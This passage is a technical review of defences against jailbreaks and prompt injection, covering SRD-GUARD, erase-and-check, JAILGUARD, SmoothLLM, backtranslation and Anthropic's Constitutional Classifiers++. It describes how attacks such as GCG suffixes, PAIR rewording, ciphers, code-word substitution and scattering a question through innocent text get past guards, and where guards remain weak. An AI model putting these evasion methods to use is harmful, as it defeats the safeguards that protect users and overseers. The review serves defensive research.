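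Defence success also counts the target model's own refusals. These matter little for the uncensored Llama model, where SRD-GUARD raised defence success by at least 70 percentage points for every attack. They matter more for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the system reached 100%, because between 47.5% and 85.2% of attacks, depending on the method, already failed with no defence. The 100% result therefore reflects both the detector and the model's safety training, and an operator whose model has weaker safety training should not expect it.

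Wang and colleagues write that SRD-GUARD intercepts every prompt from an attack called UNIATTACK before it reaches the model, but they report that the full system's defence success against UNIATTACK on the Llama model was 91%, not 100%. The statement may refer to a variant with a single scorer, which did reach 100% but also refused 37% of benign prompts.

Adding scorers did not always improve the defence. In tests on the Llama model with CIPHER, an attack that encodes the request, increasing the scorers from three to four raised defence success from 74% to 85% and cut over-refusal from 26% to 8%. Adding a fifth, the small model Phi-3-Mini, lowered defence success to 66% and raised over-refusal to 32%. Wang and colleagues suggest that Phi-3-Mini's judgments were less compatible with those of the other scorers.

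A scorer that gives every prompt a middling score can do this kind of damage. If four scorers average 6.2 for a harmful prompt and a fifth gives it a 5, the average falls to 5.96 and the prompt is no longer blocked. The same fifth score raises a benign prompt's average from 2.6 to 3.08, so the prompt loses its unconditional pass. Fixed limits such as 3.0 and 6.0 only make sense for the set of scorers that produced the averages, so an operator who replaces a scorer should test the limits again.

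The results for different numbers of rewrites are harder to explain. The table shows the same Llama model under CIPHER, with four scorers.

| Rewrites | Defence success | Over-refusal |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 63.37% | 8.47% |
| 1 | 80% | 24% |
| 3 | 81% | 16% |
| 5 | 85% | 8% |
| 7 | 82% | 12% |

Over-refusal fell from 24% with one rewrite to 8% with five. A system that blocks whenever any version scores 6.0 or more should instead block more prompts as it adds rewrites, because another rewrite can raise the maximum score but never lower it. The drop is probably not due to chance, since the margins of error in the paper's other component tests imply about 200 prompts per test, and a 16-point drop would be far outside the sampling error at that size. The rise to 12% with seven rewrites could be chance.

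The score shift may be part of the explanation. With only one rewrite, a clumsy rephrasing can make the shift positive, and the model then receives the blunter text and may refuse it. Averaging five rewrites makes this rarer. The rewriting model may also write differently when it has to produce five versions. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of these refusals came from blocking and how many from the model, which would help to test these explanations.

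Of the configurations tested, the final one, with five rewrites and four scorers, did best on both measures. The paper describes no separate set of prompts for choosing it, so its results on new prompts would probably be somewhat worse. None of the three attacks was designed to defeat SRD-GUARD.

### How extra versions add false alarms

For a rule that flags a prompt if any version looks harmful, false alarms accumulate. Suppose each of six versions wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

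1 − (1 − 0.01)⁶ = 5.9%.

If every version makes its errors on the same prompts, the combined rate stays at 1%. In general, according to *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the combined rate is at least the highest individual rate and at most the sum of the individual rates, which here would be 6%. Independent errors therefore give a rate close to the worst case.

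An operator who wants to keep the combined false-positive rate at or below 1% can allow each of the six versions a rate of about 0.17% (1% divided by six). This guarantees the limit however the errors overlap, but it requires a higher threshold for every version, so each catches fewer attacks. Adding a version is worthwhile only if it catches more attacks than the higher thresholds cause the others to miss.

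The same paper used safety classifiers to detect changes in the data that a deployed system receives, with an alarm if any classifier detected one. The best single classifier detected 46 of 49 changes, and the best pair detected 48. Adding a third classifier detected no more changes, though it could still add false alarms.

Real errors usually fall between independence and perfect overlap. *Send Probabilities, Not Answers* (2026) measured how false alarms grew with the number of cameras in teams of AI agents that each watched a scene through one camera. A team reported an object if any of its agents did. For kinds of object that were absent, the team was right 79.9% of the time with four cameras and 46.6% with 32. If the errors had been independent at the rate implied by the four-camera result, accuracy with 32 cameras would have been about 17%. The overlap slowed the growth of false alarms,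 but more than half of the 32-camera team's answers about absent objects were still wrong.

A single bad component can also dominate a maximum. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) combined five detectors of AI-generated images, one of which flagged far too many images. Taking the maximum gave an accuracy of 71.85%, about 23 percentage points below a rule that learned each detector's weight from data. The equivalent in a prompt detector would be a rewriter that often makes innocent requests sound malicious.

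Majority voting avoids most false alarms. If six versions each have an independent 1% false-alarm rate, the chance that four or more wrongly flag the same harmless prompt is about one in seven million. But a vote would miss the Base64 prompt that only one version could decode. The camera study found the same trade-off, since rules that required agreement missed objects that only one camera could see.

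Overlap among false alarms limits their total number, but missed attacks overlap too. A study by He and colleagues combined three detectors of altered images and flagged an image if any of them did. Images made to fool one detector also fooled another in 18% to 96% of cases, depending on the pair. Fooling all three at once required about 60% more distortion than attacking an undefended classifier, but the changes were still invisible to people.

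A guard is likely to make many of the same errors on different versions of one prompt. Guards that really differ may share fewer errors. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, the two detectors that disagreed least had the same architecture and differed only in their training. An operator can most simply find the combined false-positive rate by scoring every version of each prompt in a benign set and counting the prompts for which any version triggers an alarm. This requires no assumption about how much the errors overlap.

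### How scores move under paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six guard models from three families and found that scores can vary widely between paraphrases with the same meaning. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. They paraphrased language models' responses, not prompts, so their results are indirect evidence for a prompt detector.

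They sorted the original responses by how likely the guard thought each one was to be safe. Responses with a probability of 0.25 or less counted as confidently unsafe, those with 0.75 or more as confidently safe, and the rest as ambiguous. They then measured the label-flip rate, which is the share of responses with at least one paraphrase that scored on the other side of 0.5 from the original.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
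|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.1% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.5% |

Paraphrasing often made clearly unsafe responses look safe, but it rarely made clearly safe ones look unsafe. This favors using the maximum risk score across versions over using the paraphrase's score alone. If paraphrasing affects prompts similarly, taking the maximum would add few false alarms among clearly safe texts and keep the warnings that paraphrasing erases.

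The flip rate depends heavily on the style of the paraphrase, though. When Pinneri and Louizos used unusual styles such as legal language, Shakespearean English and pirate talk, the flip rate for confidently safe responses rose to between 6.47% and 49.44%, depending on the guard. A detector that took the maximum over such versions would raise many false alarms, so a rewriter for a prompt detector should write plainly.

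Some of the flips may also reflect real changes in meaning. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the original meaning. In a check against human ratings, only 64% of the sentence pairs it accepted were close enough in meaning, although stricter confidence cutoffs raised that share. One paraphrase changed "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", a narrower instruction, and the guard's safety score rose from 0.21 to 0.90.

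Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score all paraphrases of a response alike, which required choosing a target score for each set. When they used the mean as the target, the guards' safety scores drifted upwards, and some guards no longer rated any paraphrase as confidently unsafe. Labels flipped less often, but partly because the guards now labelled nearly everything safe. Their accuracy on a separate benchmark also fell, by about 0.7% of its earlier value for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones.

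The imbalance in flips probably explains the drift. Suppose five paraphrases of a harmful response get safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95. The two high scores pull the mean up to 0.38. Paraphrases of a safe response get a few low scores much less often, so the errors don't cancel over the training set.

Their alternative, the skew-aware target, first converts the probabilities to log-odds and then checks which side has the longer tail. It uses the quartiles Q₁, Q₂ and Q₃, the values below which a quarter, half and three-quarters of the scores lie:

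skewness = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁).

If a few scores are unusually safe, the skewness is positive and the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.12 for the five scores above. If a few are unusually unsafe, the target is the 75th percentile. For roughly symmetric scores, it is the 40th, which leans slightly towards caution. Training on this target raised benchmark accuracy by an average of about 1.8 percentage points for the larger models and 1.4 for the smaller ones. It also reduced the average flip rate of Llama Guard 3 8B from 44.53% to 24.66%. On the unusual styles, the benefit was less consistent, and flips of confidently safe responses became more common for three of the six guards.

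Pinneri and Louizos tested these formulas only as training targets, and the skew-aware one would be risky to use on live prompts. It treats a single unusually unsafe score as noise and moves the result towards the safer majority. That is reasonable for paraphrases with the same meaning, but in a detector that decodes and rewrites prompts, the unsafe score may come from the only version that revealed the harmful request.

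### Erase-and-check

The maximum rule has a mathematical guarantee for one narrow class of attacks. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) covers attacks that add a string of tokens to a harmful request to get it past the filter. Its method, erase-and-check, removes up to d tokens from the end of the prompt, one at a time. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

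The proof is short. Let P be a harmful request and α an added string of at most d tokens. When the method has erased exactly as many tokens as α contains, what remains is P itself. If the filter flags P, erase-and-check must flag P + α, whatever the string is and however the attacker found it. The detection rate on attacked prompts is therefore at least as high as the filter's detection rate on the same requests without an attack:

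detection rate on P + α ≥ filter's detection rate on P.

To establish a filter's guarantee, Kumar and colleagues only had to test the filter on plain harmful requests. Llama 2, instructed to act as a filter, flagged 92% of 520 such requests. DistilBERT, a small classifier they trained for the task, flagged all 120 of its test requests. When they used the DistilBERT filter without erasing, their attacks with 20 added tokens got every harmful prompt past it.

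A majority vote could not give the same protection. With a limit of 20 erased tokens, the filter checks 21 versions. If the attacker adds 12 tokens, 12 of those versions still contain some of the added string. The filter may pass all 12, which leaves at most nine flagged, less than half. A majority vote can guarantee protection only against strings up to half the erase limit.

The guarantee requires much more computation if the added tokens can be anywhere in the prompt. If they form a single block at an unknown position, the method has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens. For a 100-token prompt with d = 20, this takes about 1,800 filter calls, compared with 21 when the block can only be at the end. If the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, the method has to try erasing every combination of up to d tokens, which is about 1.3 billion combinations for the same prompt with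 d = 6. In the paper's tests, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt, although the prompts averaged only about 14 tokens.

In the simplest setting, which assumes the adversarial string is at the end, erase-and-check correctly passed at least 97% of safe prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT, even though each of its many checks could raise a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues had prepared both filters for fragments by training DistilBERT on shortened safe prompts as well as complete ones, and by telling Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was too short or incomplete. Llama 2's accuracy still dropped faster than DistilBERT's when inserted blocks required more checks. The safe prompts were also easy, such as a question about supply and demand, and benign prompts that look harmful would be a harder test.

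Checking fewer versions saves time but gives up the guarantee. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of attacks with up to 20 added tokens and took under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Another variant repeatedly removes the token whose removal most increases the harm score, and it caught over 94% after nine rounds. The attacks in both tests targeted only the filter and did not account for the erasing.

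Even the full method guarantees protection only against added tokens. The guarantee doesn't apply if the attacker rewords or encodes the request, adds more than d tokens, or starts from a request that the filter misses anyway. It usually doesn't cover a request placed inside a role-play story. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested erase-and-check on such semantic attacks, which rely on framing and meaning. In 15.72% of cases, every shortened version was still unsafe, even with up to half the prompt deleted. Among those cases, the method missed 32.16% of the jailbreaks that had worked.

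## Using the model's responses as evidence

A prompt that looks harmless can still draw a harmful response. *Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a phishing email for employee training. The request is plausible, but the email may still work on real victims, and only the response shows that. The response alone can also mislead, because the user may have pasted in a phishing email and asked for a translation or summary.

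A response also shows whether an attack worked. If the model refuses, there is nothing harmful to block. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak guardrails, notes that a guard that checks responses contributes less when the model already refuses the same requests.

### What waiting costs

A detector that needs the whole response can't decide until the model has finished writing. Chatbots usually stream their text, so users see it as the model produces it. An operator who checks only finished responses must either make users wait for the text or risk showing them harmful content before the verdict. *Kelp* (2025) criticises existing guards for both problems. The timing matters even more if software acts on the response. Zhang and colleagues describe hiring systems that email applicants automatically, and a check that runs after the email is sent is too late.

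Several newer guards check the response in pieces. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks each completed sentence while the model writes the next, and releases only the sentences that pass. The guard detected 90.5% of unsafe cases within two sentences, with a false-positive rate of 7.41%. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks every token before release.

Judging a response before it is finished introduces its own errors, because the guard can't see how the text will end. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that such guards tend to block sensitive but benign content and also miss jailbreaks. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 responses. Two existing streaming guards tended to intervene well before that token, which suggests that they were reacting to keywords.

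### How JAILGUARD scores disagreement

JAILGUARD makes the user wait for several responses because it runs the model on edited copies of the prompt and compares the answers. By default it makes eight copies, and for each one it picks at random from three kinds of edit: inserting punctuation, translating the prompt into another language and back, or inserting the string "[Mask]" at random places. It inserts "[Mask]" five times as often in the sentences with the most repeated words, because jailbreak templates tend to repeat their instructions.

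The system sends every copy to the model and turns each response into a vector, a list of numbers, by averaging ready-made vectors for its words. It then measures how similar each pair of responses is by the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

Sᵢⱼ = (Vᵢ · Vⱼ) / (‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖).

A response has a similarity of 1 with itself, and responses with unrelated wording score much lower. Row i of the resulting table lists how similar response i is to every response, including itself. JAILGUARD divides each entry by the row's total, so that the row adds up to 1 like a set of probabilities:

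Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + … + Sᵢₙ).

Finally, it compares every two rows using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) ln(Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)).

The divergence between two rows is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more. JAILGUARD flags the prompt if any of these divergences reaches 0.02.

Suppose there are only three copies, and the model complies with the first two but refuses the third. The first two responses have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and each has a similarity of 0.2 to the refusal.

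| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Total | Row after division |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.476, 0.429, 0.095 |
| Response 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.429, 0.476, 0.095 |
| Response 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.143, 0.143, 0.714 |

The divergence between the first and third rows is

0.476 ln(0.476 / 0.143) + 0.429 ln(0.429 / 0.143) + 0.095 ln(0.095 / 0.714) ≈ 0.85,

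more than 40 times the threshold. In the opposite direction, from the third row to the first, it is 1.11, because the measure is not symmetrical. The two compliant responses have a divergence of only 0.005 from each other.

Now suppose the prompt is benign and the three responses all have a pairwise similarity of 0.98. Each row contains one entry of 0.338 and two of 0.331, and every divergence between different rows is about 0.0001. But the threshold is fairly strict. If all pairs are equally similar, JAILGUARD flags the prompt once their similarity falls to about 0.79.

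This score fails if the edits break the attack in every copy. The model then refuses all the copies, the refusals resemble one another, and the divergence is close to zero. JAILGUARD therefore also flags a prompt if every response contains a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", whatever the divergence. This rule also flags benign prompts that the model refuses every time, but those users would probably have got a refusal anyway.

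The rule has no equivalent for prompt injections. If the edits break an injection in all eight copies, the model does its intended task each time. A spam filter, for example, would answer "Spam" eight times, with no disagreement and no refusal phrase. JAILGUARD would then let through the original prompt, in which the injection still works.

### What JAILGUARD catches and misses

Zhang and colleagues found that JAILGUARD was 86.14% accurate on 4,000 text attacks, half jailbreaks and half injections, and 6,000 benign prompts. The target model was GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, from 2023. In a small test with 100 attacks, using the newer GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the edit. The 86.14% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the threshold and the mix of edits using 70% of the same dataset.

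JAILGUARD's accuracy on benign prompts is "over 80%" in the paper's introduction and 86.17% in the detailed results. At 86.17%, it would flag about 1,380 of every 10,000 benign prompts, and at exactly 80% it would flag 2,000. Even at the higher accuracy, someone who sent ten benign prompts a day could expect at least one false alarm on most days. That is too many for a system that blocks prompts outright, but might be tolerable if a flag only triggers a second check.

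Many of the false alarms come from open-ended requests. "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram" produces different names each time, so the responses diverge without any attack. Responses to factual questions can diverge too. When asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, the model worded most of its responses alike, but some gave the same answer in very different words, which produced a divergence of 0.11.

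Using more copies makes such accidents more likely, because one divergent pair is enough to flag a prompt, and eight responses form 28 pairs while 32 form 496. In a test on 1,000 prompts, increasing the copies from 2 to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66.25% to 100%. But for most kinds of edit, overall accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, then fell as false alarms increased. With eight copies, each check took one to two seconds if the responses ran in parallel, and cost about one cent at GPT-3.5 prices.

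JAILGUARD also misses attacks that still work after the edits. One example asks, as part of a story, how a character could carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. The model treated this as an ordinary question.

### Voting over the responses

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) also sends edited copies of the prompt to the model, but it takes a vote on the responses. It randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each copy and checks whether each response is a successful jailbreak. If more than half are, the vote is "jailbroken"; otherwise it is "safe". The user receives one of the responses that agree with the vote.

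The method relies on edits breaking the attack more often than not. Let α be the chance that a single edited copy fails to jailbreak the model. With N copies, the chance that the vote comes out safe is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over every t from N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the vote is safe 99.4% of the time, so voting is much better than relying on one copy. With α = 0.4, it is safe only 37% of the time, slightly worse than one copy.

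GCG, an automated attack that appends a string of odd characters to a request, is well above that break-even point. Without a defence, it succeeded 98% of the time against the open model Vicuna and about half the time against Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both rates to below 1% when it used more than six copies and random character swaps. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, depends less on exact characters, and SmoothLLM only halved PAIR's success rate against Vicuna and GPT-4.

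Heavier editing does not always help. When the researchers changed 20% of the characters, the model often responded that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some automated judges classified that response as a jailbreak.

SmoothLLM also makes ordinary answers worse, because the user receives a response to an altered prompt. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A detector could avoid this by using the copies only to decide whether to flag the prompt, then letting the model answer the original. But it couldn't rely on a "safe" vote, which may mean either that the prompt is benign or that the edits broke an attack. It would have to flag the prompt when the model refuses most of the copies.

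Zhang and colleagues tested SmoothLLM in this way on their own dataset. Its best version caught 45% of the attacks, compared with JAILGUARD's 86%. Half of the attacks were injections, which usually produce no refusals to count. A vote also misses a jailbreak that fails under only one edit. In one example, the model refused one of eight copies, so SmoothLLM let the prompt through. JAILGUARD would flag such a prompt, because a single refusal differs sharply from the other responses. However, the paper's figures imply that SmoothLLM wrongly flagged about 6% of the benign prompts, less than half of JAILGUARD's share.

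The researchers also tested the effect of the scoring rule separately from that of the edits by keeping JAILGUARD's edits and replacing its divergence score with a vote on refusals. Detection fell from 86.10% to 41.80%. For this mix of attacks, how the responses were compared therefore mattered more than how the prompts were edited.

### Inferring the prompt from the response

An attacker writes the prompt but controls the response only indirectly. *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses this to infer what the user was really asking. The model first responds to the prompt, and if it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, a second model reads only the response and guesses what request could have produced it, choosing the most harmful possibility if there are several. The original model then receives this guess as a prompt.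 If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. If not, the user gets the first response unchanged.

In one example, an elaborate role-play about a criminal mastermind got the target model to produce a plan for stealing from a charity. Neither random character edits nor paraphrasing stopped it from producing the plan. The second model summed up the response as a request to steal from a high-value target, and the target model refused that request. SRD-GUARD's rewrites have a similar purpose, but its rewriter has to read the attacker's own text.

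The guess may also be wrong, and a wrong guess can cause the refusal of a benign request. The method therefore checks how likely the target model would have been to write the response O if it had received the guessed prompt S′:

l = (1/N) Σ log P(Oᵢ | S′, O₁ … Oᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the first N tokens of the response. If l falls below −2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the method discards the guess and returns the response. With Vicuna as the target, this filter raised the average quality rating of responses to benign prompts from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10 and let no more attacks through. Without any defence the rating was 6.80, so some of the loss remained.

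The table shows the share of attacks that failed under each defence. In "Response check", the target model rates how harmful its own response is. AutoDAN is an automated search that produces readable jailbreaks.

| Attack and target model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing | Response check | Backtranslation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GCG, Vicuna | 8% | 92% | 84% | 30% | 98% |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna | 4% | 24% | 30% | 12% | 96% |
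| PAIR, Vicuna | 8% | 76% | 80% | 32% | 94% |
| PAIR with access to the defence, Vicuna | 8% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 56% |
| PAIR with access to the defence, GPT-3.5 | 36% | 28% | 64% | 46% | 76% |

Backtranslation did best in every row. The share of attacks stopped fell most when PAIR could test its prompts against the defended system and revise them. On Vicuna, it fell from 76% to 2% for SmoothLLM and from 94% to 56% for backtranslation. Robey and colleagues had found that an adaptive version of GCG was no stronger against SmoothLLM than the ordinary one, but the adaptive version still relied on a fragile string of characters.

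The percentages are based on only 50 harmful requests. The scoring also favours all the defences, because a response counted as harmful only if a GPT-4 judge gave it the maximum rating of 10, so even a response rated 9 counted as a success for the defence.

Backtranslation increased the time needed for a benign prompt from 42 to 87 seconds on the researchers' hardware, while SmoothLLM took 128 seconds. Reading only the first 20 tokens of the model's reply to the guessed prompt reduced backtranslation's time to 50 seconds, since a refusal usually appears at the start.

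The method needs a target model that refuses plainly worded harmful requests, so it would do little to protect a model without safety training. Wang and colleagues also warn that the second model may be unable to read a response written in cipher. The method would probably miss many injections too, because an answer like "Not spam" doesn't suggest a harmful request.

### Judging the prompt and the response together

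A classifier can also judge the prompt and the response together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, which the AI company Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The system makes no decoded, translated or reworded copies of the input, so its results are not evidence that such copies help.

Constitutional Classifiers are guard models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version used one classifier for the prompt and another for the response, and further testing exposed two weaknesses. In the first attack, the user scatters a harmful question through a long, innocent text, such as a large piece of code, and has the model put it back together, so the prompt classifier receives only harmless fragments. In the second, the model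 replaces revealing words with innocent ones, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings". The response classifier can't identify what the words stand for without the prompt that defined them.

These disguises also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. Cunningham and colleagues were still concerned because the loss varied so much, which suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced the model's capability less.

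One solution is an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt first and then checks the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes, each time together with the prompt. A question scattered across the prompt often becomes recognisable once the model begins to reassemble it, and a code word in the response is easier to interpret alongside its definition in the prompt.

To test this, the company paid people to find jailbreaks that would get the model to answer eight questions about such weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The testers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, but with so few cases, chance alone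 would favour the exchange classifier by this much about a quarter of the time if the systems were equally robust. The search times also suggest that the exchange classifier is more robust. Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, while the only one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier needed 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce this, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to the larger classifier. It can't refuse anything itself, so its false alarms use extra computation but do not directly affect users.

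About 10% of traffic reached the larger, second-stage classifier. If that classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the smaller first-stage classifier uses about a third of a unit on every exchange, and the larger one adds a tenth of a unit on average. The first stage therefore accounts for about 77% of the total compute, so further reductions had to come mainly from that stage.

The final system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it produces thousands of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies them by learned weights, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

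p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b),

where ψₜ stands for the activations at token t, W and b are learned, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has to calculate the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

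Training the probe was harder, because each example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the positions where the probe already gave a high score:

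wₜ = exp(zₜ / τ) / Σ exp(zₛ / τ), summed over all positions s,

where zₜ is the probe's score before conversion to a probability, averaged over 16 tokens, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −3 and 2, the third position gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight too, and training strongly discourages it. The averaging prevents one unusual token from triggering a flag.

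If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

This is a weighted mean of log-odds, so a strongly benign score from the classifier can outweigh a mildly suspicious score from the probe. The combination did better than either component alone on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attack tests. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used to measure this result, but equal weights did almost as well. The probe's scores correlated less closely with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's scores did, which suggests that the probe makes different mistakes.

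The next table compares the four systems. The refusal rates come from real traffic, and the compute figures are relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
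| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier and one-eighth as much as the two classifiers run in sequence. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all queries. Anthropic had reported a refusal rate of 0.38% for its original 2025 system. Both intermediate systems had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

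JAILGUARD's false-positive rate of 14% is not directly comparable with these figures. Anthropic's system is designed to detect only content related to a few kinds of weapon, which most conversations don't involve, while JAILGUARD is designed to detect jailbreaks and injections of every kind. The 0.05% refusal rate also includes any harmful requests that the system correctly blocked.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, no tester found an attack that made the final system answer all eight questions with half the detail of an unprotected model. The paid testers also found no such attack on the two classifiers run in sequence, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and substantial effort. The probe is an obvious target in the final design, because an attack that keeps its score low never reaches the larger classifier.

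Other developers are adopting similar designs. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard that reads the protected model's internal states, classifies the prompt before the response begins, and then scores each token. It can send flagged content to a slower guard that reasons about the case.

### Scoring intent and harm separately

An exchange classifier gives one score for the whole conversation, so it doesn't show whether the prompt or the response caused the alarm. Thota and colleagues (June 2026) split the assessment between two language models. The Task Analyst assesses what the user is trying to do, and the Safety Analyst assesses whether the response would help someone cause harm. Both see the prompt and the response. They first work independently, then read each other's assessments and may revise their own. A third model, the Judge, makes the decision before the user sees anything.

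When there is a disagreement, the Judge's instructions are to block the exchange if the response contains detailed, usable instructions for serious harm, even if the user's stated purpose sounds legitimate. The Judge should allow the response if the purpose is clearly benign and the Safety Analyst has found only sensitive words or topics. In the phishing example, the Judge would probably allow an explanation of how such emails work but block a finished email that imitates a real bank.

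The researchers compared the Judge with simpler rules. They measured false-positive rates on benign prompts about sensitive topics. The last column shows how often attacks succeeded after another language model rewrote them to look educational or defensive.

| Who decides | Harmful exchanges caught | False positives | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Task Analyst alone | 77.9% | 10.8% | 28.6% |
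| Safety Analyst alone | 89.1% | 17.2% | 16.4% |
| Block if either objects | 94.1% | 22.1% | 9.6% |
| Block only if both object | 70.4% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Judge, after two rounds | 91.8% | 6.2% | 7.3% |

Blocking whenever either analyst flags a problem works like taking the maximum of two scores, and false alarms accumulate in the same way. The Judge caught slightly fewer harmful exchanges than this rule but raised less than a third as many false alarms.

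Whether prompts or responses were more useful as evidence depended on the threat. For malicious code, a version given only responses had an F1 score of 0.889, compared with 0.821 for one given only prompts. For prompt injection, the prompt-only version did better, with 0.846 against 0.811. A version given both scored 0.927 for malicious code and 0.934 for prompt injection.

The paper also reports that only 4.1% of standard attacks got past the full system. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where the system missed 8.2% of harmful exchanges, although the two tests may have used different examples. The rewritten attacks are a limited test because the model that rewrote them had information about the system's general design but, unlike PAIR in the attacks on backtranslation, did not use the system's decisions to improve its prompts.

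Each check took 2.81 seconds and 1,740 tokens, about twice as much of each as a single model that reasoned before deciding. Thota and colleagues therefore recommend the system as a second stage for uncertain or high-risk exchanges. It also keeps no memory between sessions, so a user could spread a harmful project over several conversations without any single conversation revealing it.

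## Setting the threshold

A threshold should follow from the share of false alarms the operator can tolerate. Suppose the limit is 1%. The operator collects benign prompts from real users, leaves out any that helped to train or tune the detector, and runs the rest through the complete pipeline, with every transformation and the aggregation rule in place. The threshold is the score that 99% of these prompts stay below. Tehabsim and colleagues write it as

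τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

where C is the benign sample, s(x) the combined score of prompt x, α the tolerable false-positive rate and Q the quantile. The operator then measures the true-positive rate on attacks that played no part in any of these choices.

The threshold has to be set on the complete pipeline because the false alarms of its parts add up. In *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), three warning signals that each flagged 5% of benign prompts together flagged about 14%.

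The source of the benign prompts matters just as much. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the language model it was protecting. The small sample doesn't explain this, since equally small samples of real prompts gave lower false-positive rates. When the threshold was set on real prompts, MTK's average detection rate on one Llama model fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because the higher figure had depended on a false-positive rate above the 5% target.

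Research papers often don't choose the threshold in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets its 1% threshold on the same benign data it reports results for, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) fixes the threshold at the 99th percentile of benign scores and keeps it there when the attacks change, which is closer to an operator's situation.

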